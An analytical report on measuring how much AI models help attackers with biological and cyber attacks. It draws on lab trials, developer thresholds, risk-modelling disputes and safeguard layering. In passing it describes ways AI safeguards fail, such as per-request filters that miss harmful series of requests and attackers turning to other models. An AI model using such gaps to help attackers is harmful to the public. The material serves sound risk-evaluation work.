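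Results are less impressive when agents have to use specialised biological software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, tested seven models. They were good at identifying a suitable program for a stated function, with many scoring at or near 80 percent, but all did worse when they had to work out the function from a realistic scenario. Most could run the two programs tested, but not every time, and they often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes when working unsupervised. Giving the agent more biological detail didn't reliably help. Proprietary models often refused tasks that touched on dangerous viruses.

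Agents on practice networks also used to fail through slips of this kind but have since improved quickly. Design work on a computer gives agents similarly quick feedback, so they may plausibly improve at it too. But a design that passes a computer check may still fail in a test tube. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which uses a simulator to score plans for joining DNA, warns that the simulator can't capture all the variation in materials, handling and growth. It also reports only the first error that blocks a plan, so a low score doesn't show whether the later steps would have worked.

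### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence about physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they were not necessarily new to biology. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

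The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Staff taught them safety and told them the goal of each task, but not how to achieve it. Participants had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, but could not ask another person for help. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

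The five tasks, all using harmless material, were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus, and measuring RNA. The main outcome, registered in advance, was success at all three middle tasks, which Hong and colleagues call the core sequence.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
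|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

(Some of the percentages are calculated from the published ratios and differences.)

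Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core sequence. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have done better than the internet group. The confidence interval for the ratio is wide enough to include AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter and AI multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but the tasks turned out much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the sequence. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

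After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI raised the chance of success at 85.5 percent. They had not registered this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three necessary stages, with all else equal, the chance of completing all three would be almost 2.9 times as high. The same model's estimate for the core sequence itself was only 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35). The typical gain on one task is therefore a poor guide to the gain over several.

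People with AI also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and more people completed each step with AI than without it, except for the final step of cloning. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier in cell culture, with fewer attempts. In a longer trial, some of that progress might have led to more successes, or people might have stalled at the same hard steps.

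### What the task results suggest about skill

In the trial, the AI group did better at cell culture and slightly worse at cloning, although neither difference was significant across all participants. The cell culture difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. Someone who thinks AI supplies information but not tacit knowledge would instead expect it to help more with cloning, which depends more on choosing the right materials and reading genetic sequences. Keeping cells alive depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether they are healthy, which teachers usually pass on in person.

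Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Access to AI multiplied the odds by about 1.8, but heavier use of AI did not predict success.

The results also show that multiplying average success rates can be misleading. Anyone who produced the virus had already succeeded at cell culture, so the people who completed the core sequence were those who managed both cloning and virus production. In the internet group, 18 percent of all participants succeeded at cloning, compared with five of the nine who produced the virus. In the AI group, 16 percent of all participants succeeded at cloning, compared with four of the 14 who produced the virus. Capable people tended to succeed at both tasks, as the professionals did in the earlier example. An analyst who multiplied the internet group's two average rates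 would expect fewer than two people to complete the sequence, but five did.

The trial measured several stages, but participants didn't have to use the product of one task in the next. The organisers supplied fresh materials for virus production, partly for safety, so a person whose cloning had failed could still succeed at the virus task.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

A later analysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, suggests that some of the failures at cloning had little to do with laboratory skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) draws on the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. (Christopher Rodriguez is not the Rodriguez of the Google DeepMind paper.)

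Before doing any practical work, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and by what method. They could make this choice entirely on a computer. The original trial recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many had asked for several pieces, of which only some were right, and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks gave a different picture of what happened to the AI group:

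| Stage of the cloning task | People left | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial in the AI group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Produced the right result | 12 | 41% |

By the original count, 12 of the 56 people who had the right materials succeeded (21 percent), which makes practical work look like a severe bottleneck. By the new count, 12 of 29 succeeded (41 percent). Practical work is still the hardest stage by that count, but a stage that needs no laboratory skill is nearly as hard.

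If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who made the right choice may also have been more careful in the laboratory than the rest. The analysts say that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway.

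They also report that 2026 models no longer make the mistakes they examined and cope better with badly written questions. The trial's cloning result is therefore likely to be out of date, and a new trial could well find more uplift. How much more is less clear, because even with better advice, participants will still sometimes contaminate a sample or describe a problem wrongly. No laboratory trial of beginners with 2026 models appears to have been published yet. The main other published trial, a 2025 pilot with ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory, found a slight and statistically insignificant benefit.

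### The dispute over the laboratory barrier

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Peppin and colleagues, argues that a claim about AI and biological risk needs a sound account of the whole chain of stages and a reliable way of testing it. They found the existing studies immature and often speculative. On this view, a high score on a virology test shows that AI can help with part of one stage, but gives little information about how likely an attack is.

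SecureBio's researchers think many people rely too heavily on laboratory work as a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object to using the term "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before. On their scale of skills, a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a procedure reliably in weeks or months. Learning to diagnose new failures takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, so the years of training an expert needs may not protect anyone.

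They point out that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, including high-schoolers, enter a yearly competition in engineering biological systems. This is good evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. But most of those students had teachers, working equipment and tested procedures, which an attacker working alone and in secret would lack.

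The Boston trial supports part of each argument. Around four in five participants learned to measure liquids accurately, and more than half kept cells alive, without a teacher and within eight weeks. Only about one in seventeen completed the core sequence, even with unlimited attempts. Jia and colleagues could reply that eight weeks is short and an attacker has no deadline, while their opponents could reply that the organisers had supplied the laboratory, the materials and a clear definition of success.

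How much AI helps depends on which skills an attack requires. If basic skills are enough, an AI that gives correct instructions and answers questions patiently removes much of the difficulty. If an attacker will eventually face a failure that no guide describes, the AI has to diagnose it from a beginner's description. The Virology Capabilities Test suggests that models are good at diagnosis when an expert describes the problem, but nobody has measured how they do when a confused beginner describes it over several months. Hong and colleagues found some signs that beginners may get less help. Both groups in their study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to the AI.

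Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect" but shows signs of modest help, including with tasks that involve tacit knowledge. That conclusion seems right for models from the summer of 2025. It shouldn't reassure anyone about later models, because the AI group did worse than the internet group only at cloning, the task on which the models often gave bad advice.

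### What AI companies concluded in 2026

Most trials have focused on beginners, but AI companies have also begun to test experts. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model) describes a planning trial with 33 biologists with doctorates. Those with AI averaged 0.64, about 1.7 times the 0.37 average of those with only the internet. This gain was statistically significant, unlike the gain for experts in OpenAI's 2024 study, but the assessors did not consider any of the plans fully workable.

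The ratio is smaller than the 2.53 from Anthropic's earlier trial, but that doesn't make it less worrying. The experts started from a higher score, so they had less room to improve, and they already have the laboratory skills that beginners lack. Sandberg and Nelson's model suggests that when an attack has many necessary steps, strong actors are more likely to carry it out. Helping an expert get closer to completing a plan may therefore add more risk than helping a beginner start one.

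Anthropic distinguishes between known and novel weapons. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concludes that the model has not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model can help an actor find and apply existing knowledge about a known weapon, but a novel weapon would require someone to discover something and show that it works, which depends on experiments as well as reasoning.

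These are the company's judgements about its own products, and outsiders can't check most of the underlying tests. Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because publishing the tests in full could help an attacker. The conclusion about novel weapons also depends on how much of the discovery work an AI can do by computer. RAND's results with design software suggest that agents can start this work but can't yet do it reliably.

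### Stages without a measurement

Dividing OpenAI's five stages into planning and physical work shows where the evidence runs out.

| Stage | Evidence on planning | Evidence on physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | OpenAI and RAND trials, 2024 | None needed |
| Acquisition | OpenAI trial; Anthropic's plans cover it as part of a longer route | None: Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials |
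| Magnification | OpenAI trial; newer tests of laboratory knowledge and design | Hong and colleagues tested basic skills on a small scale with harmless material |
| Formulation | OpenAI trial | None |
| Release | OpenAI trial | None |

The table has only one partly filled entry for physical work, and it covers skills needed before trying to produce anything in quantity. The Soviet and Japanese cases suggest that producing a larger quantity and keeping it usable bring difficulties that small-scale success doesn't reveal. Nobody has published a trial of AI help with either task, and a realistic one would be dangerous even with careful supervision. For formulation and release, analysts will probably have to keep relying on specialists' judgement and the incomplete records of old weapons programmes.

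Researchers could safely measure much more about acquisition. An actor has to set up a workplace, deal with suppliers and avoid attracting attention, and Hong and colleagues deliberately removed all three problems. A trial could ask beginners to equip a laboratory for an innocent project, with and without AI, and record how long it took and what they forgot. AI might help a good deal, since much of this work is correspondence, comparison and planning.

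Automated laboratories are another gap in the evidence. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a system in Shanghai in which AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and operate the instruments. The system could reduce the practical skill its users need, but it still requires skilled people, even if they are not the ones making the requests. People built and configured it, prepared its materials, refilled its supplies, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations used only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells, and the study did not test beginners.

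There is also no published laboratory trial of AI help for experienced people. They may gain more at the bench than beginners because they can use the advice better, or gain little because they already know enough. The planning trials suggest a gain, but the beginners in Boston showed that good results on a computer don't always carry over to the laboratory.

Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project, obtained biological materials, run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent, or released one. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that AI couldn't help a person with those stages, because few people attempt them and a failed attempt may never become public.

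## Where should safeguards go if attackers can change route?

Most of the calculations so far follow one actor along one pathway. They can help estimate how likely a given plan is to succeed, but they are a poor basis for deciding where to put a safeguard, because an attacker who finds one route blocked may take another. Risk analysts argued about this problem long before AI entered the discussion, and one of the sharpest disputes concerned a computer model that the United States government used to rank biological threats.

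### A terrorist is not a storm

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment of the risk from deliberate releases of 28 biological agents. It used an *event tree*, a diagram that branches wherever events could go more than one way and gives each branch a probability. Engineers use event trees to study reactor accidents, in which pumps and valves fail by chance. The National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* includes a diagram of the model that places the attacker's choices of target and agent in the same sequence as producing and releasing the agent.

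The Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment relied on specialists' estimates of how likely terrorists were to make each choice, and its model treated those estimates like the chance of a hurricane. In 2008 a National Research Council committee called this a fundamental problem. It argued that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input", because terrorists observe a country's defences and adjust to them. The committee advised the department to correct the assessment before basing decisions on it.

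Suppose ransom gangs have two ways into a company's network. A deceptive letter works 40 percent of the time, and a password bought from another criminal works 30 percent of the time. In the past, 80 percent of gangs used letters and 20 percent bought passwords. The company then trains its staff, which cuts the letters' success rate to 10 percent.

| | Chance that a gang gets in |
|---|---|
| Before the training | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.38 |
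| After the training, if gangs choose as before | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14 |
| After the training, if every gang takes the better route | 0.30 |

An analyst who keeps the old figures of 80 and 20 percent will report that the training cut the danger by 63 percent. If the gangs switch to passwords, the training cut the danger by only 21 percent. The old figures were correct, but they described how gangs behaved before the training changed their options.

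An attacker who can choose any one route has the best chance of success on the strongest route available, so blocking that route can reduce the chance only to that of the next best. In Schneier's example, a safe owner pays his employee more to make bribery harder, and the thief turns to threats instead.

### What the defenders of event trees replied

DHS (2008) responded to a draft of the review by saying that its method did take account of intelligent adversaries, because the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had first discussed how terrorists think and what they want. According to DHS, committee member Stephen Pollock had agreed at a meeting that an analyst could do this.

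DHS also criticised the committee's alternative models, which assumed that an attacker always chooses whatever causes the most harm. DHS thought this unrealistic because a biological attack has many complicated and unintuitive steps, and even the government's own models couldn't always predict the consequences. It thought a model should use the consequences that terrorists *expect*, but said that the data for this did not exist.

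Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), two of whom had written a supporting note for DHS, developed the defence in the journal article *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. They held that estimating the probability of a terrorist's action is not fundamentally different from estimating that of a natural event, since both estimates depend on what the analyst knows at the time.

That is a fair defence of a snapshot. If a well-informed analyst says that 80 percent of gangs use letters, the figure already reflects the gangs' reasoning about the defences they face now, and it may describe them better than any model of perfect attackers. But anyone who wants to know what would happen after a new safeguard or AI model is introduced has to ask the analyst again each time. DHS wanted its assessment to guide investment in defences, so the committee's objection holds for that purpose.

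Brown and Cox (2011) added in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that an attacker can learn things before choosing a plan. Gerald Brown had also sat on the committee. In their example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan A has a 0.3 chance of working and plan B has a 0.6 chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the death toll of one plan to 100,000 or the toll of each to 200,000. Plan B looks like the better choice for the attacker, so the defender might guard against B alone.

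Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 0.4 chance that it won't, in which case the attacker switches to A. Guarding against B alone saves 540,000 lives on average, while spreading the defence over both plans saves 576,000. Knowing in advance whether B will work also raises the attacker's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.72 (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), without making the attacker any more skilled.

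Brown and Cox suggest that better information for the attacker can also reduce the threat. An attacker who can check both plans will give up when neither would work, which happens 28 percent of the time. By their numbers, though, this doesn't help the defender much. The chance of a successful attack is still 72 percent, because the called-off attacks would have failed anyway.

### Models in which the attacker chooses

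*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of a National Academies review, offers three replacements. One keeps the tree but has the attacker choose the option with the highest expected damage at each decision point. Another uses game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

The remaining method has three moves. The defender invests in protection that the attacker can see, the attacker picks the most damaging attack against it, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever the investment provided. If d is the defence, a the attack and m the response, the defender looks for

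min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

The company's choice is simple to calculate if the last move is left out. Training alone leaves the gangs with a 0.3 chance of success, through passwords. Suppose that spending the same money on protecting passwords would cut that chance to 0.1. The gangs would then go back to letters, where they have a 0.4 chance. Suppose also that splitting the money would bring both routes down to 0.2. Each route would get less protection than if all the money went to it, but the split is the best of the three choices because it lowers the gangs' best chance to 0.2.

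The committee accepted that this method prepares for the worst case. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, tried to avoid relying on either the worst case or the fixed percentages. They consider it unrealistic to assume, as game theory usually does, that opponents know each other's aims and beliefs when both sides hide them. In their method, the defender describes the attacker's decision, puts a range of values on everything uncertain, and calculates how often each choice would look best to the attacker.

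For the gangs, an analyst might assume that after the training a gang will guess the letter's chance of success at anywhere from 0 to 0.2 and the password's at anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, with every value equally likely. The password then looks better to about 94 percent of gangs, while the other 6 percent misjudge the options and keep writing letters. The overall chance of getting in is about 0.29, which is close to the worst case of 0.30 and far from the 0.14 that the fixed percentages gave. This method makes the attacker's choice an output, as the committee wanted, and allows for attackers' mistakes, as DHS wanted. However, the analyst has to estimate what strangers believe, and the ranges in this example are invented.

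In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) applied several of these techniques to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radiological material, because the techniques differ in assumptions and results. Anyone who quotes a risk figure for a terrorist attack should therefore also say which method produced it.

### When AI makes a neglected route the best one

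Suppose gangs could also get into the company through an unknown flaw in its software. Finding one is hard, so this route has only a 0.05 chance of working, and no gang uses it. An AI model that is good at finding flaws raises that chance to 0.5. After the staff training, a gang's best option was a password, so its chance of getting in rises from 0.3 to 0.5. An event tree based on past attacks would show no increase, because it would multiply the improvement by the share of gangs that had taken this route, which is zero.

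If the AI had raised the chance only to 0.25, the gain at that stage would still have been fivefold, but a gang limited to one route would have kept buying passwords. The earlier rule that a fivefold gain at one stage gives a fivefold gain overall applies only to actors already on that route. For everyone else, help with a route makes no difference until that route becomes better than their current one, and then it can suddenly make a large difference. Even if tests show a model improving steadily at one stage, an evaluator can't predict when that will happen without also estimating the actor's next-best option.

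AI may also help attackers choose a route. DHS thought that terrorists would often choose badly because they could not model the results of their early decisions. An AI model that can compare plans, or identify the step at which each is likely to fail, would weaken that argument even if it did not help carry out any of them. The attacker in Brown and Cox's example gained 12 percentage points from one correct answer. Attackers may not listen, however, since the cult Aum Shinrikyo carried on after its animal tests had failed.

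An actor may also decide not to attack at all. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who acts only when the chance of success reaches some level. If that level is 0.05, the gang that started with a 0.01 chance does not attack. AI help that raises its chance at development from 0.1 to 0.5 raises its overall chance to 0.05, so it goes ahead. If a hundred such gangs had this help, all would attack and about five would succeed, whereas none would attack without it.

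A gang decides whether to try based on its own estimate of its chances, which may be wrong. If a chatbot's fluent answers persuade a hundred gangs that each has a 0.05 chance of success when the true chance is still 0.01, they will all try and one will probably succeed. Uplift studies can't detect this effect, because their participants have already agreed to try. Researchers could measure it by asking people, before and after using a model, how likely they think they are to finish and whether they would start.

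### One checkpoint or many layers

Policymakers can put most of their effort into one stage that attackers find hard to avoid, or spread it over many stages. The best-known checkpoint in biosecurity is *nucleic acid synthesis screening*. Under it, companies that make DNA and related molecules to order check whether the requested sequence could be dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The check happens when a design on a computer becomes a physical material, so it can work no matter how good the AI that helped with the design was.

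Batalis describes the American version as it stood in December 2024. A 2023 executive order on AI and a framework from the White House science office required suppliers to attest that they screened orders for federally funded research. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that May he told the science office to revise or replace the framework. The 2024 rules are therefore a useful example of how to build such a checkpoint, but a poor guide to American law in late 2026.

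Even in 2024 the requirement was tied to federal money, so it did not cover privately funded customers. Synthesis is also only one of the interchangeable routes through acquisition, and Anterola and colleagues treat a stage as a true chokepoint only if every route goes through it. Synthesis does not meet that standard, but screening is a good safeguard on that route and still worth having, especially if the other routes need skills or contacts that most actors lack.

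Batalis favours layers of safeguards across the whole process, which her report divides into planning and physical execution. Better disease surveillance and better methods of tracing an agent to its source could deter people from starting, because they may not try if they expect to fail or be caught. Later safeguards include reviewing research proposals, registering anyone in the country who holds certain dangerous agents, and screening orders. She regards safeguards on AI models as one more layer, which would prevent only some kinds of harm. The other layers also work against attackers who use no AI.

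Batalis lists more measures than any one attacker would face. Most research oversight depends on federal funding, so it wouldn't cover a group working in secret without a grant. Some of the measures are meant to prevent accidents in legitimate laboratories. Batalis recommends that policymakers first decide whether a measure is meant to prevent accidents or deliberate attacks.

The advantage of layers also depends on whom each layer stops, because layers that all stop the same people give much less protection than their number suggests. If a checkpoint stops 90 percent of the actors who go through it, but 40 percent of all actors can go round it, about 46 percent get past. If there are instead four layers with no way round, and each independently stops 30 percent of the people who reach it, only 24 percent get past all four. But suppose half of the actors are beginners, whom each layer stops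 60 percent of the time, and the other half are professionals, whom no layer ever stops. The first layer still stops 30 percent overall, but 51 percent get past all four, which is worse than the single checkpoint.

Access to a powerful AI model can serve as a checkpoint too. Anterola and colleagues calculate that to keep the yearly cyber harm from one of the most capable models below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut misuse to about 1.5 percent of its level under open public access. They chose many of the inputs themselves and treat the figure as a target for auditors. The calculation also assumes that an attacker turned away by one company doesn't get the same help from another company or from a model that anyone can download. A model's own filter can miss a harmful series of requests if it judges each one separately, because each may look ordinary.

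### Which stages set off a developer's safeguards

AI companies publish *thresholds*, which describe the abilities or harms that oblige them to add safeguards. The cyber thresholds below come from tables by Anterola and colleagues and by the Frontier Model Forum. Companies often revise their thresholds, so later versions may differ.

| Company and level | Threshold, shortened | Part of the attack it covers |
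|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | One stage or all of them |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model develops working exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | One stage or all of them |
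| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | The model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | None named |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automated compromise, from start to finish, of a well-protected corporate network | All stages |
| Microsoft, Medium | The model helps low-skilled people with simple deception by partly automating separate tasks | Separate tasks |
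| Anthropic, from February 2026 | No cyber threshold | None |

OpenAI's High level fits the analysis of stages best because an AI that only found and exploited flaws could reach it without being able to run an attack. However, the word "bottlenecks" could mislead evaluators, since a stage is a bottleneck only for actors on a particular route. The flaw-finding AI in the last example mattered because it opened a route that gangs had been ignoring, and an evaluator who looked only for the obstacles that today's attackers struggle with might not have tested it.

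Google DeepMind's level is based on the resulting harm, whichever stage the help enters and whichever route the attacker takes. In principle, that solves the problem of attackers changing route. But to apply it, the company has to forecast how attackers would behave with and without the model, and DHS had great trouble with forecasts of that kind.

Anthropic's policy used to list cyber operations as a concern without settling what would count as crossing a threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the category. The Frontier Model Forum's table still shows the older wording. Two months later the difference between the companies had practical results. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High after tests in which it sometimes finished the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack, and introduced safeguards and restricted access. Mythos Preview did better on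 the same attack, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross. (Anthropic did restrict access to the model, so the lack of a threshold did not mean a lack of caution.)

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first, for known weapons, concerns significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. The second, for novel weapons, concerns help to stronger groups that could cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Both refer to creating or obtaining a weapon *and* deploying it, so they cover the whole route. The policy doesn't specify which test results would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Instead, it requires a compelling argument about the overall risk.

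With this approach, it is hard to decide how much help with parts of the route amounts to significant help with all of it. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold. It adds that, read literally, "significant help" with novel weapons is something many models already give, but that this reading doesn't match the risk it has in mind.

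OpenAI's biological High level covers help that lets novices create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Without that fixed baseline, each company could compare its model with others on the market and conclude that it added little, because attackers could switch to another model. If every company did this, none would ever cross a threshold.

### Waiting for a whole chain

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all companies. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once testers could distinguish its model's rate of completing the 32-step attack from zero, using 100 million tokens per run and a fixed test setup. They chose zero because any other number, such as 5 percent, would need its own justification. No model released before 2026 had finished the attack. An outside tester can check the result. Under this rule, OpenAI and Anthropic would both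 have had to strengthen their safeguards in April 2026.

The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, which is meant to stop the decision from depending on one lucky run. Under the method named, however, a single completion in ten runs already puts the lower end at about 0.0025, so one lucky run is enough. Ten runs can also miss the ability, since a model that completes the attack 5 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of failing all ten. The rule therefore detects the first observed completion, and requiring reliable completion would take a higher threshold and more runs. The token budget also matters, because success rates were still rising at 100 million tokens.

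The proposal also has higher levels for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into hardened targets. Anterola and colleagues suggest a separate test for finding unknown flaws, which is one important kind of bounded help. The test has 1,507 tasks based on real flaws, and the best model they cite solves about 20 percent of them. A separate test is sensible because a model could be excellent at finding flaws and still fail halfway through a network intrusion, so it might reach a supposedly higher level without reaching the lowest one.

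A test of complete attacks would miss other short contributions from AI. In Anterola and colleagues' own model, phishing, business email fraud and common malware account for about 73 percent of the additional yearly harm ($49.65 billion of $67.90 billion). An AI can make a criminal better at these without being able to take over a network. The share is uncertain, because Anterola and colleagues divided up the baseline harm themselves, and they think defenders' own AI is strongest against these attacks. But even if the true share were half as large, the test would overlook more than a third of the harm.

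The test also starts with access to the network, so it doesn't measure help with getting in. It doesn't measure what a person could do with an unfinished run, either. Evaluators could measure this by giving human specialists the logs and access from failed runs, then recording how many reach the end and how long they take.

In biology there is no complete attack on which to run such a test, and nobody should create one. If developers waited for a model to complete the whole chain, they would be waiting for a real attack. They therefore have to set their thresholds by what a model can do at individual stages and by who could complete the rest.
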